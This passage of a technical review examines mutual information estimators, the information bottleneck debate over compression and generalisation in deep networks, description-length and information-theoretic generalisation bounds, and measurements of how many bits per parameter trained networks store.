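Suppose that X has a million equally likely values and T copies it, so the true I(X;T) is about 20 bits. Suppose also that the critic scores matching pairs F and all others 0. An independent draw produces a match one time in a million, so 1,000 such draws will almost certainly contain none. The second term is then estimated as ln 1 = 0, and the estimate equals F, which has no upper limit. With the exact average, the right-hand side could never exceed the true value.

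*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) shows that even with the best critic, the variance of such an estimate can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. Keeping the estimate steady takes a batch on the order of e^I examples, where I is the mutual information in nats. For 20 bits, that is about a million examples. The original MINE paper claimed that far fewer samples were enough, but McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality in its proof. *ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates mutual information between experimental time series, still calls high variance "a well-understood limitation" of neural estimators.

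InfoNCE avoids the high variance but has a hard ceiling. Its critic tries to pick out the real partner of x from K candidates. In the notation used here, the formula that *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) gives for the estimate is the average of

log₂ [ f(x,t) / ((1/K) Σ f(x,tₖ)) ],

where f is a positive score and the sum runs over all the candidates. The real partner is one of them, so the sum is at least f(x,t). The fraction is therefore at most K, and the estimate is at most log₂ K. With 1,024 candidates it cannot exceed 10 bits. To reach the 12 bits of the 2017 network, the batch would have to be at least as large as the complete set of 4,096 patterns. In tests on artificial Gaussian data, *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) found that small batches gave InfoNCE estimates with low variance but a large bias, which grew in step with the true value.

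The mutual information that both methods estimate is infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs, and the result depends on the critic and the batch size. Geiger compares three studies that used neural or related estimators. One found compression in the deep layers from the first epoch, another found it at the end of training and mainly in the early layers, and the third found it only when training penalised large weights. The studies used different networks and datasets, so the estimators may not be the only reason the results differ.

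McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating H(X) and H(X|T) separately. Their method trains one model to predict X without T and another to predict it with T, then subtracts the second estimate from the first. Each estimate is an upper bound on an entropy, but their difference is not a bound in either direction. The method can give large values from a feasible number of samples, though it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

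### Information about what, given what?

A question about mutual information must specify two variables, what the observer already knows, and where the remaining randomness comes from. Much of the trouble comes from leaving some of this out. For I(X;T) in a trained network, the observer knows the weights and only the input varies, so X determines T and the answer is trivial. Several other questions have more useful answers.

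The most common way to measure mutual information in a deterministic network is to add noise. Goldfeld and colleagues add it inside the network, which makes mutual information well defined, but for a different network from the one people use. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy argue that a tanh network with noise of about 0.01 is a reasonable proxy for the deterministic one. A researcher can also leave the network unchanged and add noise only to the recorded activations. This measures the network people use, but nothing in the network determines how much noise to add, and the results need not obey the data processing inequality.

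Another option is to measure mutual information at the computer's finite precision. Real activations have a limited number of digits, so their mutual information with the input is never infinite. Saturated neurons also lose information because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1. At ordinary precision, however, most of the measured information comes from digits that hardly affect the output. For the neuron that copies X, every additional binary digit adds one bit, so the twentieth digit counts as much as the first. Binary networks avoid this problem because each neuron has only one digit and the next layer uses it.

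A third possibility is to treat the weights W as unknown. They might come from repeated training runs with different random starting points, so that the same input no longer always gives the same activation. The measured information then describes the training procedure, not a particular network. Suppose X is the two coin flips from the earlier example, and a neuron copies the first flip in half of all runs and the second flip in the other half. In every trained network, the neuron holds 1 bit about X. For an observer who does not know which run produced the network, it holds only 0.5 bits, because its value is uncertain whenever the flips differ. A compromise is to vary the weights only slightly around one network's trained values and measure how much information survives, though the answer depends on how large the changes are.

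The remaining option is to choose different variables. Many pairs give meaningful values in an ordinary deterministic network, because neither variable determines the other:

| Information between | What the observer knows | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| the input and a layer | the weights | the input, which fixes the layer |
| two neurons | the weights | the input |
| two tokens in a generated text | the prompt and the weights | the random choice of each token |
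| the answers to two prompts | the prompts and the training data | the weights, from one training run to another |

Only the first row is trivial.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) replaces the activations with a discrete variable. In a ReLU network, each input switches some neurons on and leaves others at 0. All inputs with the same on-off pattern form a region in which the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. The paper measures how much information an input's region gives about its label. This quantity is finite and can be estimated without choosing a bin width. Across 75 small networks, estimates of it had a correlation of 0.91 with binned estimates of I(T;Y).

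The sample limit still applies, because in wide or deep networks nearly every example falls in its own region. Standard corrections for small samples did not help. One overcorrected and gave negative values, and the others left the estimates within 0.07 bits of the ceiling. Merging regions with nearly the same linear function lowered the estimates in narrow networks but had almost no effect in layers of 50 neurons. Merging also requires choosing a tolerance for treating two functions as the same.

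In a control experiment, the researchers trained a network with three layers of 25 neurons on randomly shuffled labels. The network did not learn to distinguish the seven classes, and classified only 15.9% of test examples correctly by their true labels. Yet its estimated mutual information with the true labels was 2.43 bits, out of a possible 2.64. The regions were so small that most contained examples of only one class.

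## Does compression happen during training, and does it explain generalisation?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, that noise in stochastic gradient descent causes the compression, and that compression is largely why deep networks generalise. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested all three claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018) and concluded that none holds in general. Later researchers have found compression in more kinds of network than Saxe and colleagues did, but they have found less support for the claims about its cause and its benefits.

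### Which networks compress

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the 2017 result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they divided the range of activations that occurred during training into 100 equal bins. The estimate of I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalised well. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a kernel density estimator.

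A model with one hidden neuron and a normally distributed input explains the difference. With tanh, the estimate rises at first as the neuron's weight w grows, then falls towards 1 bit as the neuron saturates, much as in the earlier four-input example. With ReLU, the negative half of the inputs always lands in the bin containing 0, while the positive half spreads over more bins as w grows, so the estimate never falls.

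Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on OpenReview, the website where the paper was under review. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022) recounts that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing "how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues repeated their measurements with two other estimators and again found no compression in ReLU layers. A third group, using its own estimator, did find both phases in the disputed ReLU network.

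The objection about estimation had some merit. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the largest activation in a ReLU network can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If one set of bins covers every layer and epoch, nearly all activations in some layers fall into the lowest bin. The three researchers therefore chose separate bins for each layer and epoch, with the same number of distinct activation values in each bin.

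With these bins, the result depended on the random starting weights. Some ReLU networks compressed first and fitted afterwards, some only fitted, and in others the hidden layers hardly moved in the information plane. Averaged over 50 sets of starting weights, I(X;T) was roughly constant. Tanh networks compressed most, but networks using three activation functions without an upper limit (ELU, Swish and centred softplus) also compressed on average. ReLU networks compressed strongly when training included an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights.

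Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the choice of bins by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values. Each layer received the rounded values from the previous layer, so the entropy of a layer was its true I(X;T). On the 2017 task they used all 4,096 input patterns, which also removed sampling error. I(X;T) fell in the output layer and the last hidden layer with tanh, but only in the output layer with ReLU. Binning therefore did not create the compression in the 2017 experiment, although it may have made more layers appear to compress than actually did.

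*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* goes further, with hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1. Its authors, Nothnagel and Geiger, ran 125 experiments three times each, for a total of 375 networks. Each network trained for 3,000 epochs on the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The experiments varied the layers and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. For each layer, the researchers calculated a compression factor:

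ϱ = (Î_max − Î_end) / Î_max.

Î_max is the highest estimate of I(X;T) in any epoch, and Î_end is the average over the last 50 epochs. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 has a compression factor of 25%.

A large majority of the experiments reached at least 25%. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer ended at slightly more than log₂ 10 bits (about 3.3), which suggests that it had reduced the images to about ten patterns, one for each digit.

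The factor is positive whenever I(X;T) peaks before the end of training, so a positive factor does not establish a separate compression phase. In all the runs that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, I(X;T) was highest in the first epoch, so it began to fall while the network was still fitting. They suggest that random starting weights give binary layers many different patterns, whereas ordinary layers start with small activations that occupy few bins. If so, the early rise in the 2017 curves is also partly due to binning.

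A network can also compress part of its input without reducing its total information about the input. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 were irrelevant. I(X;T) for the whole input did not fall. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the relevant ones increased. The network discarded irrelevant information, as the theory predicts, but did so during fitting.

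These disagreements are typical of the field. In Geiger's 2020 review, six of the 20 entries in the table of studies reported compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results.

### Training without gradient noise

Saxe and colleagues tested whether gradient noise causes compression by removing the noise. They trained tanh and ReLU networks with stochastic gradient descent and with full-batch gradient descent, which has no such noise because it computes each update from the entire training set rather than a random sample. Each network's curves in the information plane were largely the same under the two methods. Tanh networks compressed with or without the noise, and ReLU networks did not compress in either case.

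Saxe and colleagues also weakened the timing argument, which linked the start of compression to the change from drift to diffusion. They found this change in every network they examined, including linear networks that never compressed.

Their theoretical objection is that even if diffusion makes the weights as random as possible, given a low training error, this gives no general reason for I(X;T) to be low in any one network. The randomness describes how the weights differ between training runs, whereas H(X|T) describes uncertainty about the input in a single trained network. For example, the neuron that copies a different coin flip from run to run still holds 1 bit about the input in every run.

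The experiments suggest that compression has other causes, such as the saturation of tanh neurons and penalties on large weights. The training method may still affect how much compression occurs. Geiger cites an experiment in which stochastic gradient descent compressed the output layer more than Adam did. Adam is a method that adapts the step size for each weight.

### Generalisation without compression

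If compression explained generalisation, networks that compress should generalise better than networks that do not. Saxe and colleagues found examples of all four combinations:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network on the 2017 task | tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| Did not compress | ReLU network on the 2017 task, and a linear network | another linear network |

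These were small networks, and the measurements of compression depended on bins or added noise. Invertible networks provide a cleaner counterexample because the input can be reconstructed exactly from any hidden layer, so I(X;T) doesn't have to be estimated. One way to build an invertible layer is to split its input into two halves, a and b, and output a and b + F(a), where F can be any function, including a small neural network. Subtracting F(a) from the second half of the output recovers b.

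If every hidden layer is invertible, I(X;T) equals H(X) throughout training, so it cannot explain any improvement on new inputs. Geiger notes that networks built to be invertible can classify well. He adds that many ordinary networks with wide or convolutional layers are almost invertible on their test data, even after binning. Some of these networks achieved state-of-the-art results at the time, so he concludes that compression cannot be necessary for good generalisation.

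Every classifier, including one that overfits, discards information in its final step, since a label such as "cat" does not determine the photograph. Before that step, an invertible network can move images of the same class closer together and separate the classes, which makes the label easier to read without losing any information about the image. The counterexample therefore shows that generalisation doesn't require discarding input information before the final step, but it leaves open whether clustering helps.

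A difference in measured compression may also have no effect on the output. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute exactly the same function but have different values of I(X;T) once a researcher adds noise to measure it. For instance, let a neuron multiply a normally distributed input of variance 1 by w, and let the output multiply the result by 1/w. With measurement noise of variance 1,

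I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²).

This is 0.5 bits for w = 1 and 3.3 bits for w = 10. The output equals the input in both cases, so the two networks make the same errors on any new data.

### A bound that counts what the weights have learned

Compression could still help networks generalise without being necessary for it. The input-compression bound was meant to show this, but its proof assumes that the map from X to T is independent of the training examples. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*

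They start with a map that really is independent of the training set, such as layers that an engineer has trained on other data and then frozen. For n examples, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between training and test error is at most of order

√[(I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n].

I(X;T|Y) is the information that T contains about the input beyond what the label gives. For a layer computed from the input alone, it equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y). In the two-bit example, it is 1 bit for a layer that copies both bits and 0 for a layer that keeps only the first bit, the target. A layer can therefore reduce I(X;T|Y) to 0 without losing any information about the label, whereas reducing I(X;T) to 0 would lose all of it.

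The older bound contains 2^I(X;T), whereas this one grows only with the square root of the surplus information. The new guarantee is much stronger for layers that hold many bits, but compression tightens it less. Going from 12 bits to 6 makes the older bound about eight times smaller, but shrinks the new one by a factor of only about 1.4.

When the network learns the map from the same examples, the main quantity becomes

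√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(W;S)) / n],

where S is the training set and W stands for the weights up to that layer. I(W;S) measures how much those weights reveal about the training set. This term deals with the memorising network that defeated the older bound. That network's weights have to store the label of every training example, so I(W;S) grows with n and the bound stays large.

The bound holds for every layer, so the layer with the smallest sum gives the best guarantee. Deeper layers tend to hold less surplus information about the input, but more weights lie before them, so I(W;S) is higher.

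The theorem requires a limit on the loss and finite sets of possible inputs and maps. Kawaguchi and colleagues justify the finite sets by the finite precision of computers, and they also extend the theorem to cases where I(X;T|Y) is infinite. A researcher may use the binned value of I(X;T|Y), but has to add to the bound twice the largest change in loss that binning could cause. Wider bins reduce the information term but increase the added term, so the choice of bin width can no longer make the bound arbitrarily small.

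To test the formula, they trained 540 image classifiers on parts of CIFAR-10 and estimated both terms. The smallest sum over layers had a correlation of 0.85 with the gap between test and training loss, compared with 0.72 for the best measure of the layers alone and 0.29 for information in the weights alone. The sum has almost no advantage in rank correlation, where it scores 0.86 and the best measure of the layers scores 0.85. These figures depend on estimators that add noise to the activations, and a correlation does not show that lowering either term would improve a network.

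The proof is also in dispute. *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) argues that the bound actually depends on H(T|Y) + H(W). For a deterministic layer, H(T|Y) equals I(X;T|Y), so replacing the first term changes nothing. Replacing the second term with H(W) matters more, because H(W) also counts randomness unrelated to the data, such as the random starting weights. If the objection is right, the guarantee may be far too weak to be informative about a large network.

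Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the information bottleneck as one way to control generalisation error, but "not the only or necessary way". *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) also gives lost information a partial role. It derives bounds that depend on the information lost in irreversible layers, the largest possible loss and a generalised conditional entropy of the features given the labels.

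### Compression and accuracy in trained networks

Chelombiev and colleagues tested whether more compressed networks are more accurate. They found a significant correlation between compression and accuracy in the output layer, but not in the hidden layers. Geiger considers the output-layer correlation plausible, because a network produces fewer distinct output patterns as it becomes more confident. Output compression may therefore be a sign of successful learning, not a cause of it.

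Nothnagel and Geiger compared I(X;T) with validation accuracy, both averaged over the last 50 epochs. For each type of network and layer, they calculated a rank correlation across different strengths of weight decay and repeated runs. A positive correlation means that layers with less information about the input belonged to less accurate networks. Their 19 correlations divide as follows, with p < 0.05 as the threshold for significance:

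| Dataset | Compressed layers did worse | Compressed layers did better | No significant relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 task | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Two of the four results for the 2017 task come from layers too wide for reliable estimates. Without those two results, compression was still associated with lower accuracy more often than with higher. The effects were often large in both directions, from 0.86 for one FashionMNIST design to −0.76 for one MNIST design.

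This is partly because a layer can compress by losing either irrelevant information or information that the task needs. In the extreme case, a constant layer loses both. Weight decay also complicates the comparison. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose and then fell as weight decay increased, so the sign of the correlation could depend on which strengths the researchers included. In the MNIST design with the correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay increased I(X;T) and reduced accuracy, which Nothnagel and Geiger found surprising and did not explain.

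These results do not contradict the correlations that Kawaguchi and colleagues reported, because those correlations were with the generalisation gap, not accuracy. A network that compresses its input can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. For example, a network with a constant layer does equally badly on training and test data, so its gap is close to 0 even though its accuracy is no better than chance.

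### Two alternative measures

Some researchers have responded to these problems by changing the quantity that should fall. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, base their version on synergy, the information that several inputs give jointly but not separately. For N input features, they define it as

Syn(X→Y) = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)],

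where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. If Y is the exclusive-or of two coin flips, neither flip alone says anything about it, so the synergy is 1 bit. If Y is simply the first flip, the synergy is 0.

They argue that functions with more synergy generalise better, and replace I(X;T) with

(1/2N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)].

Q is a version of the network's output that gives more weight to pairs of output and label that occur together more often than chance predicts. This term is low if the output depends on features in combination. It fell during training with all five activation functions in the main comparison, including the ReLU, while the standard measure fell only with tanh. It also fell in image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers.

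This does not support the original claim, because the new term measures the relation between input features and the output and does not directly measure what a hidden layer keeps. Westphal and colleagues still estimate it by binning, and for images they first reduce the pixels to 50 components. Their theorem connecting the new objective to the old one assumes perfect training accuracy, so Q equals Y and the new term depends only on the data. For the two coin flips, it is 0 if the target is the exclusive-or and 0.5 bits if the target is the first flip, whichever network has learned the task. It therefore cannot distinguish networks that generalise from those that fit the training data equally well but do not generalise.

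In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) ask how much of a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output. They sampled small patches of the input to convolutional layers in trained image classifiers, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from each layer's output. Recoverability is the fraction of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces on new images. In seven of nine ImageNet networks, it fell from about 1 in the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer.

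Much of this loss comes from the network's design. Recoverability was lower when a layer had few output channels relative to the number of directions in which its input varied. To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues compared each layer with a randomly weighted layer of the same shape. On average, trained weights preserved less than random ones in 10 of 13 models, but the differences were small, from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

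Copying only the directions of the trained weight matrices (their singular vectors) into a random layer raised recoverability in 11 of 13 models, while copying only their relative strengths (the singular values) lowered it in all 13. A linear decoder can miss information that is still present, so low recoverability does not prove that the information is gone. The experiment examined networks after training and did not test generalisation, but it gives little support to the idea that learning consists mainly of discarding input.

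### Verdict on the three claims

Some networks do compress during training, including some where researchers can calculate I(X;T) exactly. But a distinct compression phase after fitting is not a general feature of deep learning. Whether one appears depends on the activation function, the starting weights and the penalties used in training, and in ordinary networks also on the method used to estimate I(X;T).

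Tanh networks compress in much the same way with or without gradient noise, so the noise does not explain compression in general.

Compression does not explain why deep networks generalise. Invertible networks generalise without it, and some other networks overfit even though they compress. At most, theory currently supports the weaker claim that a layer with little surplus information about the input can have a better generalisation guarantee if the weights that produce it also store little about the training set. The proof of this guarantee is disputed.

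## How many bits does a trained network store?

Kawaguchi and colleagues' guarantee depends on how much information a layer keeps about an input and how much the weights keep about the training set. The weights are the network's only record of its training data. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits on disk, but this is a poor measure of what it has learned, because the file was just as large before training and many digits of the trained weights could change without affecting the output.

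### Codes for a model and its data

One way to count only the useful bits is to measure description length. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a dataset in as few bits as possible. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model and then the data, encoded with the model's help. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) writes the total as

|H| + |D:H|,

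where |H| is the length of the model and |D:H| is the length of the data given the model. An outcome to which the model assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so |D:H| is the model's total cross-entropy loss, which training usually tries to reduce.

A string of 1,000 bits, 900 of which are 1, takes 1,000 bits to store without a model. With the model "each bit is 1 with probability 0.9", the string takes 469 bits and the percentage takes another 7, for a total of 476. If the model lists the whole string, the data needs no further bits, but the model itself takes 1,000. Choosing the model with the smallest total therefore favours models that describe a pattern over models that memorise the data. Researchers also use such codes to score probes and explanations of networks.

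For a neural network, the hard part is |H|, because writing out every weight gives far too large a number. A prequential code avoids this by never transmitting the weights:

1. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure.
2. The sender encodes the first example using the network's current predictions.
3. The receiver decodes the example, and both train on it, so their networks stay identical.
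4. They repeat this for every example, until the receiver has both the data and the trained network.

The message costs the sum of the losses on each example just before the network trains on it. This pays for the data and the model together. To isolate the model, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, subtract what the same data would cost under the final network:

model length ≈ Σ [log₂(1/Pᵢ(zᵢ)) − log₂(1/P_final(zᵢ))],

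where Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on example zᵢ. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For example, suppose a network trains on 5,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 16, and its loss falls from 4 bits per token to 2:

| Tokens | Loss per token | Excess over the final loss | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
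| 2,001–3,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 3,001–4,000 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole message takes 13,600 bits, and encoding the same tokens with the final network would take 10,000. The difference, 3,600 bits, is the estimated length of the model, and calculating it does not require the number of weights.

The subtraction is a heuristic because both lengths are upper bounds on the shortest possible ones, so their difference is not a bound in either direction. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, requential coding, in which a student network learns from examples that a teacher network generates. Each step adds roughly the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's to the code length. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long to run as the prequential method. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger, but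 the two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order.

### A generalisation bound for the weights

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, connect the information in the weights to generalisation. Let S be a training set of n independent examples and W the weights that training produces from it. For a loss between 0 and 1, their theorem gives

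|average gap| ≤ √(I(S;W) / 2n),

with I(S;W) in nats. The average is over possible training sets and any randomness in training. A more general version allows unlimited losses, provided that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution.

If the weights were independent of the training set, the training examples would be no different from new ones, and the average gap would be 0. I(S;W) measures how far S and W are from independence, and a small departure can shift the average gap only slightly. The training error is an average of n losses, so it varies less as n grows, which is why n appears in the denominator.

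With 10,000 examples and 100 nats (144 bits) in the weights, the average gap is at most 0.07. If the memorising network that violated the input-compression bound is trained on coin-flip labels, its weights hold at least 10,000 bits (6,931 nats). The weight-based bound is then at least 0.59, above the true gap of 0.5.

I(S;W) is hard to measure because it describes a training procedure across many possible training sets and cannot be computed from one network. The size of the file gives an upper limit, but it is too loose to be useful. A million 32-bit weights could hold 32 million bits, and with 10,000 examples that would give a bound of 33 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) adds that the weights may contain information about the training set that the network does not use in its predictions, so it looks for bounds based on the prediction function.

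### Information as tolerance to noise

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, measure the information in a single trained network by how much noise its weights tolerate. If a weight can change a lot without raising the training loss, a few digits are enough to store it. They choose a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and then look for a distribution Q that minimises

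average training loss under Q + β D(Q‖P).

The information in the weights at level β is D(Q‖P) for the best Q. In the simplest case, Q is the trained weights plus random noise. More noise brings Q closer to P, which lowers D(Q‖P) but raises the loss. As in the information bottleneck, β sets the trade-off between the two.

Suppose a weight has a trained value of 1, and P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, it holds 6.6 bits. At 0.1 it holds 3.3 bits, and at 0.5 it holds 1.2. The tolerated noise depends on the curvature of the loss. When P is broad, quadrupling the curvature halves the tolerated noise and adds one bit.

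The number of bits in a network's weights depends on the choice of P and β. If P is the average of Q over all possible training sets, the expected information is I(S;W), the quantity in Xu and Raginsky's bound. If P and Q are both normal, the number depends on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's predictions. Fisher information is much easier to compute than I(S;W), but in a one-dimensional toy model it overestimated I(S;W) by orders of magnitude. Smaller training batches reduced both quantities in that model.

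Achille and colleagues also use the tolerated noise to get a finite version of I(X;T). They add this noise to the weights and define effective information as the information about the input that a layer's activations still contain. They show, under several approximations, that effective information falls as the Fisher information in the weights falls. The activations may contain more information about the input, but the network does not use it for the task.

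Curvature gives the wrong number of bits for some weights. Suppose the loss rises as w² when a weight w moves away from its best value, 0. To make the excess loss 16 times smaller, w has to be 4 times as precise, which takes 2 more bits. If the loss rises as w⁴, w only has to be twice as precise, which takes 1 more bit. The curvature of w⁴ at 0 is 0, so a calculation based on curvature treats this weight as if it had no effect on the loss.

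Singular learning theory, the statistics of models with such flat minima, replaces curvature with the local learning coefficient, λ. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. λ is ½ for a loss of w², ¼ for w⁴ and 0 for a weight with no effect. An ordinary statistical model with k independent parameters has λ = k/2, and a network with many flat directions has a smaller λ.

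With n examples, the weights have to be precise enough to keep the excess loss to about 1/n, which takes about λ log₂ n bits. For 65,536 examples, that is 8 bits for w² and 4 bits for w⁴. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that, when there are many examples, a two-part code exists whose excess length depends on λ. The paper also estimates λ for Pythia, a family of open language models, and finds that it correlates closely, in some cases linearly, with how far the models can be compressed by methods such as storing the weights at lower precision.

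### Measuring capacity in bits per parameter

Another approach is to train a network on data with a known number of bits and see how many it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated short biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. These attributes and a random pronoun carry 47.6 bits per person. In a dataset of a million people, each name adds about 7 bits, so the total is about 55 million bits of knowledge.

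They trained GPT-2-style models on the biographies from scratch and calculated what each model had learned from its loss on the names and attributes alone. If a model still needs 10 bits to specify a person's attributes, for example, it has learned the other 37.6 bits. Across sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters, the best models stored 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

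Junk training data also reduced how much useful knowledge the models stored. When it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about 20 times less. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced this loss to a factor of 2.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. The data had no patterns to learn, and each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If encoding a sequence with the trained model takes only 300 bits, the model has memorised the other 404. As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

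Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision raised it by only 9%. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. These figures are lower limits, because training may not find the best weights.

A model can also save bits on real text by learning the language. Morris and colleagues therefore counted only the bits it saved beyond those saved by a reference model trained on more text. Small models memorised their training text until the text exceeded their capacity. They then memorised less and began to generalise, which the paper links to grokking. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token if it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as one model they mention did.

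The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure covers the facts a model learns from English sentences, but not what it learns about the sentences themselves. Morris and colleagues' figure is for arbitrary content after a million training steps. Neither figure shows how many bits a particular language model has stored.

### Revisions from 2026

The number of bits stored per parameter depends on which weights are trained and for how long. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-sequence test on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. Training all the weights of a small model gave 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier result, but adapters stored only 2.0 to 3.4. Among adapters of about the same size, those on MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and those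 on attention layers 2.03. Stopping after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 lowered the results by 14 to 34%.

One adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. This rose to 3.23 when Tan and colleagues also trained a single number that scaled the model's output scores. The adapter could already hold that much information, but without this scaling the frozen model could not produce confident enough predictions.

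The training method also affects how much of its capacity a network uses. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers of a training task. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the answers, stored 92% of the secret bits. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret that could earn a reward.

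*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, appear to have found a much higher capacity. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the narrowest model that could memorise them all. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, which contain about 700,000 bits, the model needed 4,617 parameters outside its table of token vectors, or about 150 bits for each of those parameters.

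However, every subject and object had its own token, so the table held 99% of all the parameters. When all parameters were counted, the six largest datasets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. In a further test, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the number of tokens from 9,217 to 192. The required width rose from 6 to 45, which suggests that the table had been storing much of the information.

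| Study | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in biographies | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | random token sequences, in an adapter | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.78 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, larger datasets | 2.04 to 2.19 |

Evidence from full-sized language models is less direct. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. This fits the idea that size limits factual knowledge, but Li counted correct answers rather than bits, so the results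 do not support one figure in the table over another.

### Epiplexity: structure for a limited observer

Random sequences can fill a network's weights without teaching it anything it could use elsewhere. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, that counts only the structure in a dataset. It starts from a two-part code with a limit on computation. Among all programs P that can generate and evaluate the data within a given time, they take the one that minimises

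|P| + average of log₂(1/P(data)).

The length of this program, |P|, is the epiplexity of the data. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that an observer with that much computing time cannot predict.

A string of fair coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns each bit a probability of ½. A repeating string such as 010101 has little of either. The definition differs most from Shannon's for pseudorandom numbers, which a short program generates from a short seed. Their Shannon entropy is at most the length of the seed. An observer without the time to recover the seed can only guess each bit, so for that observer the time-bounded entropy is nearly the full length of the output, but the epiplexity is still close to 0.

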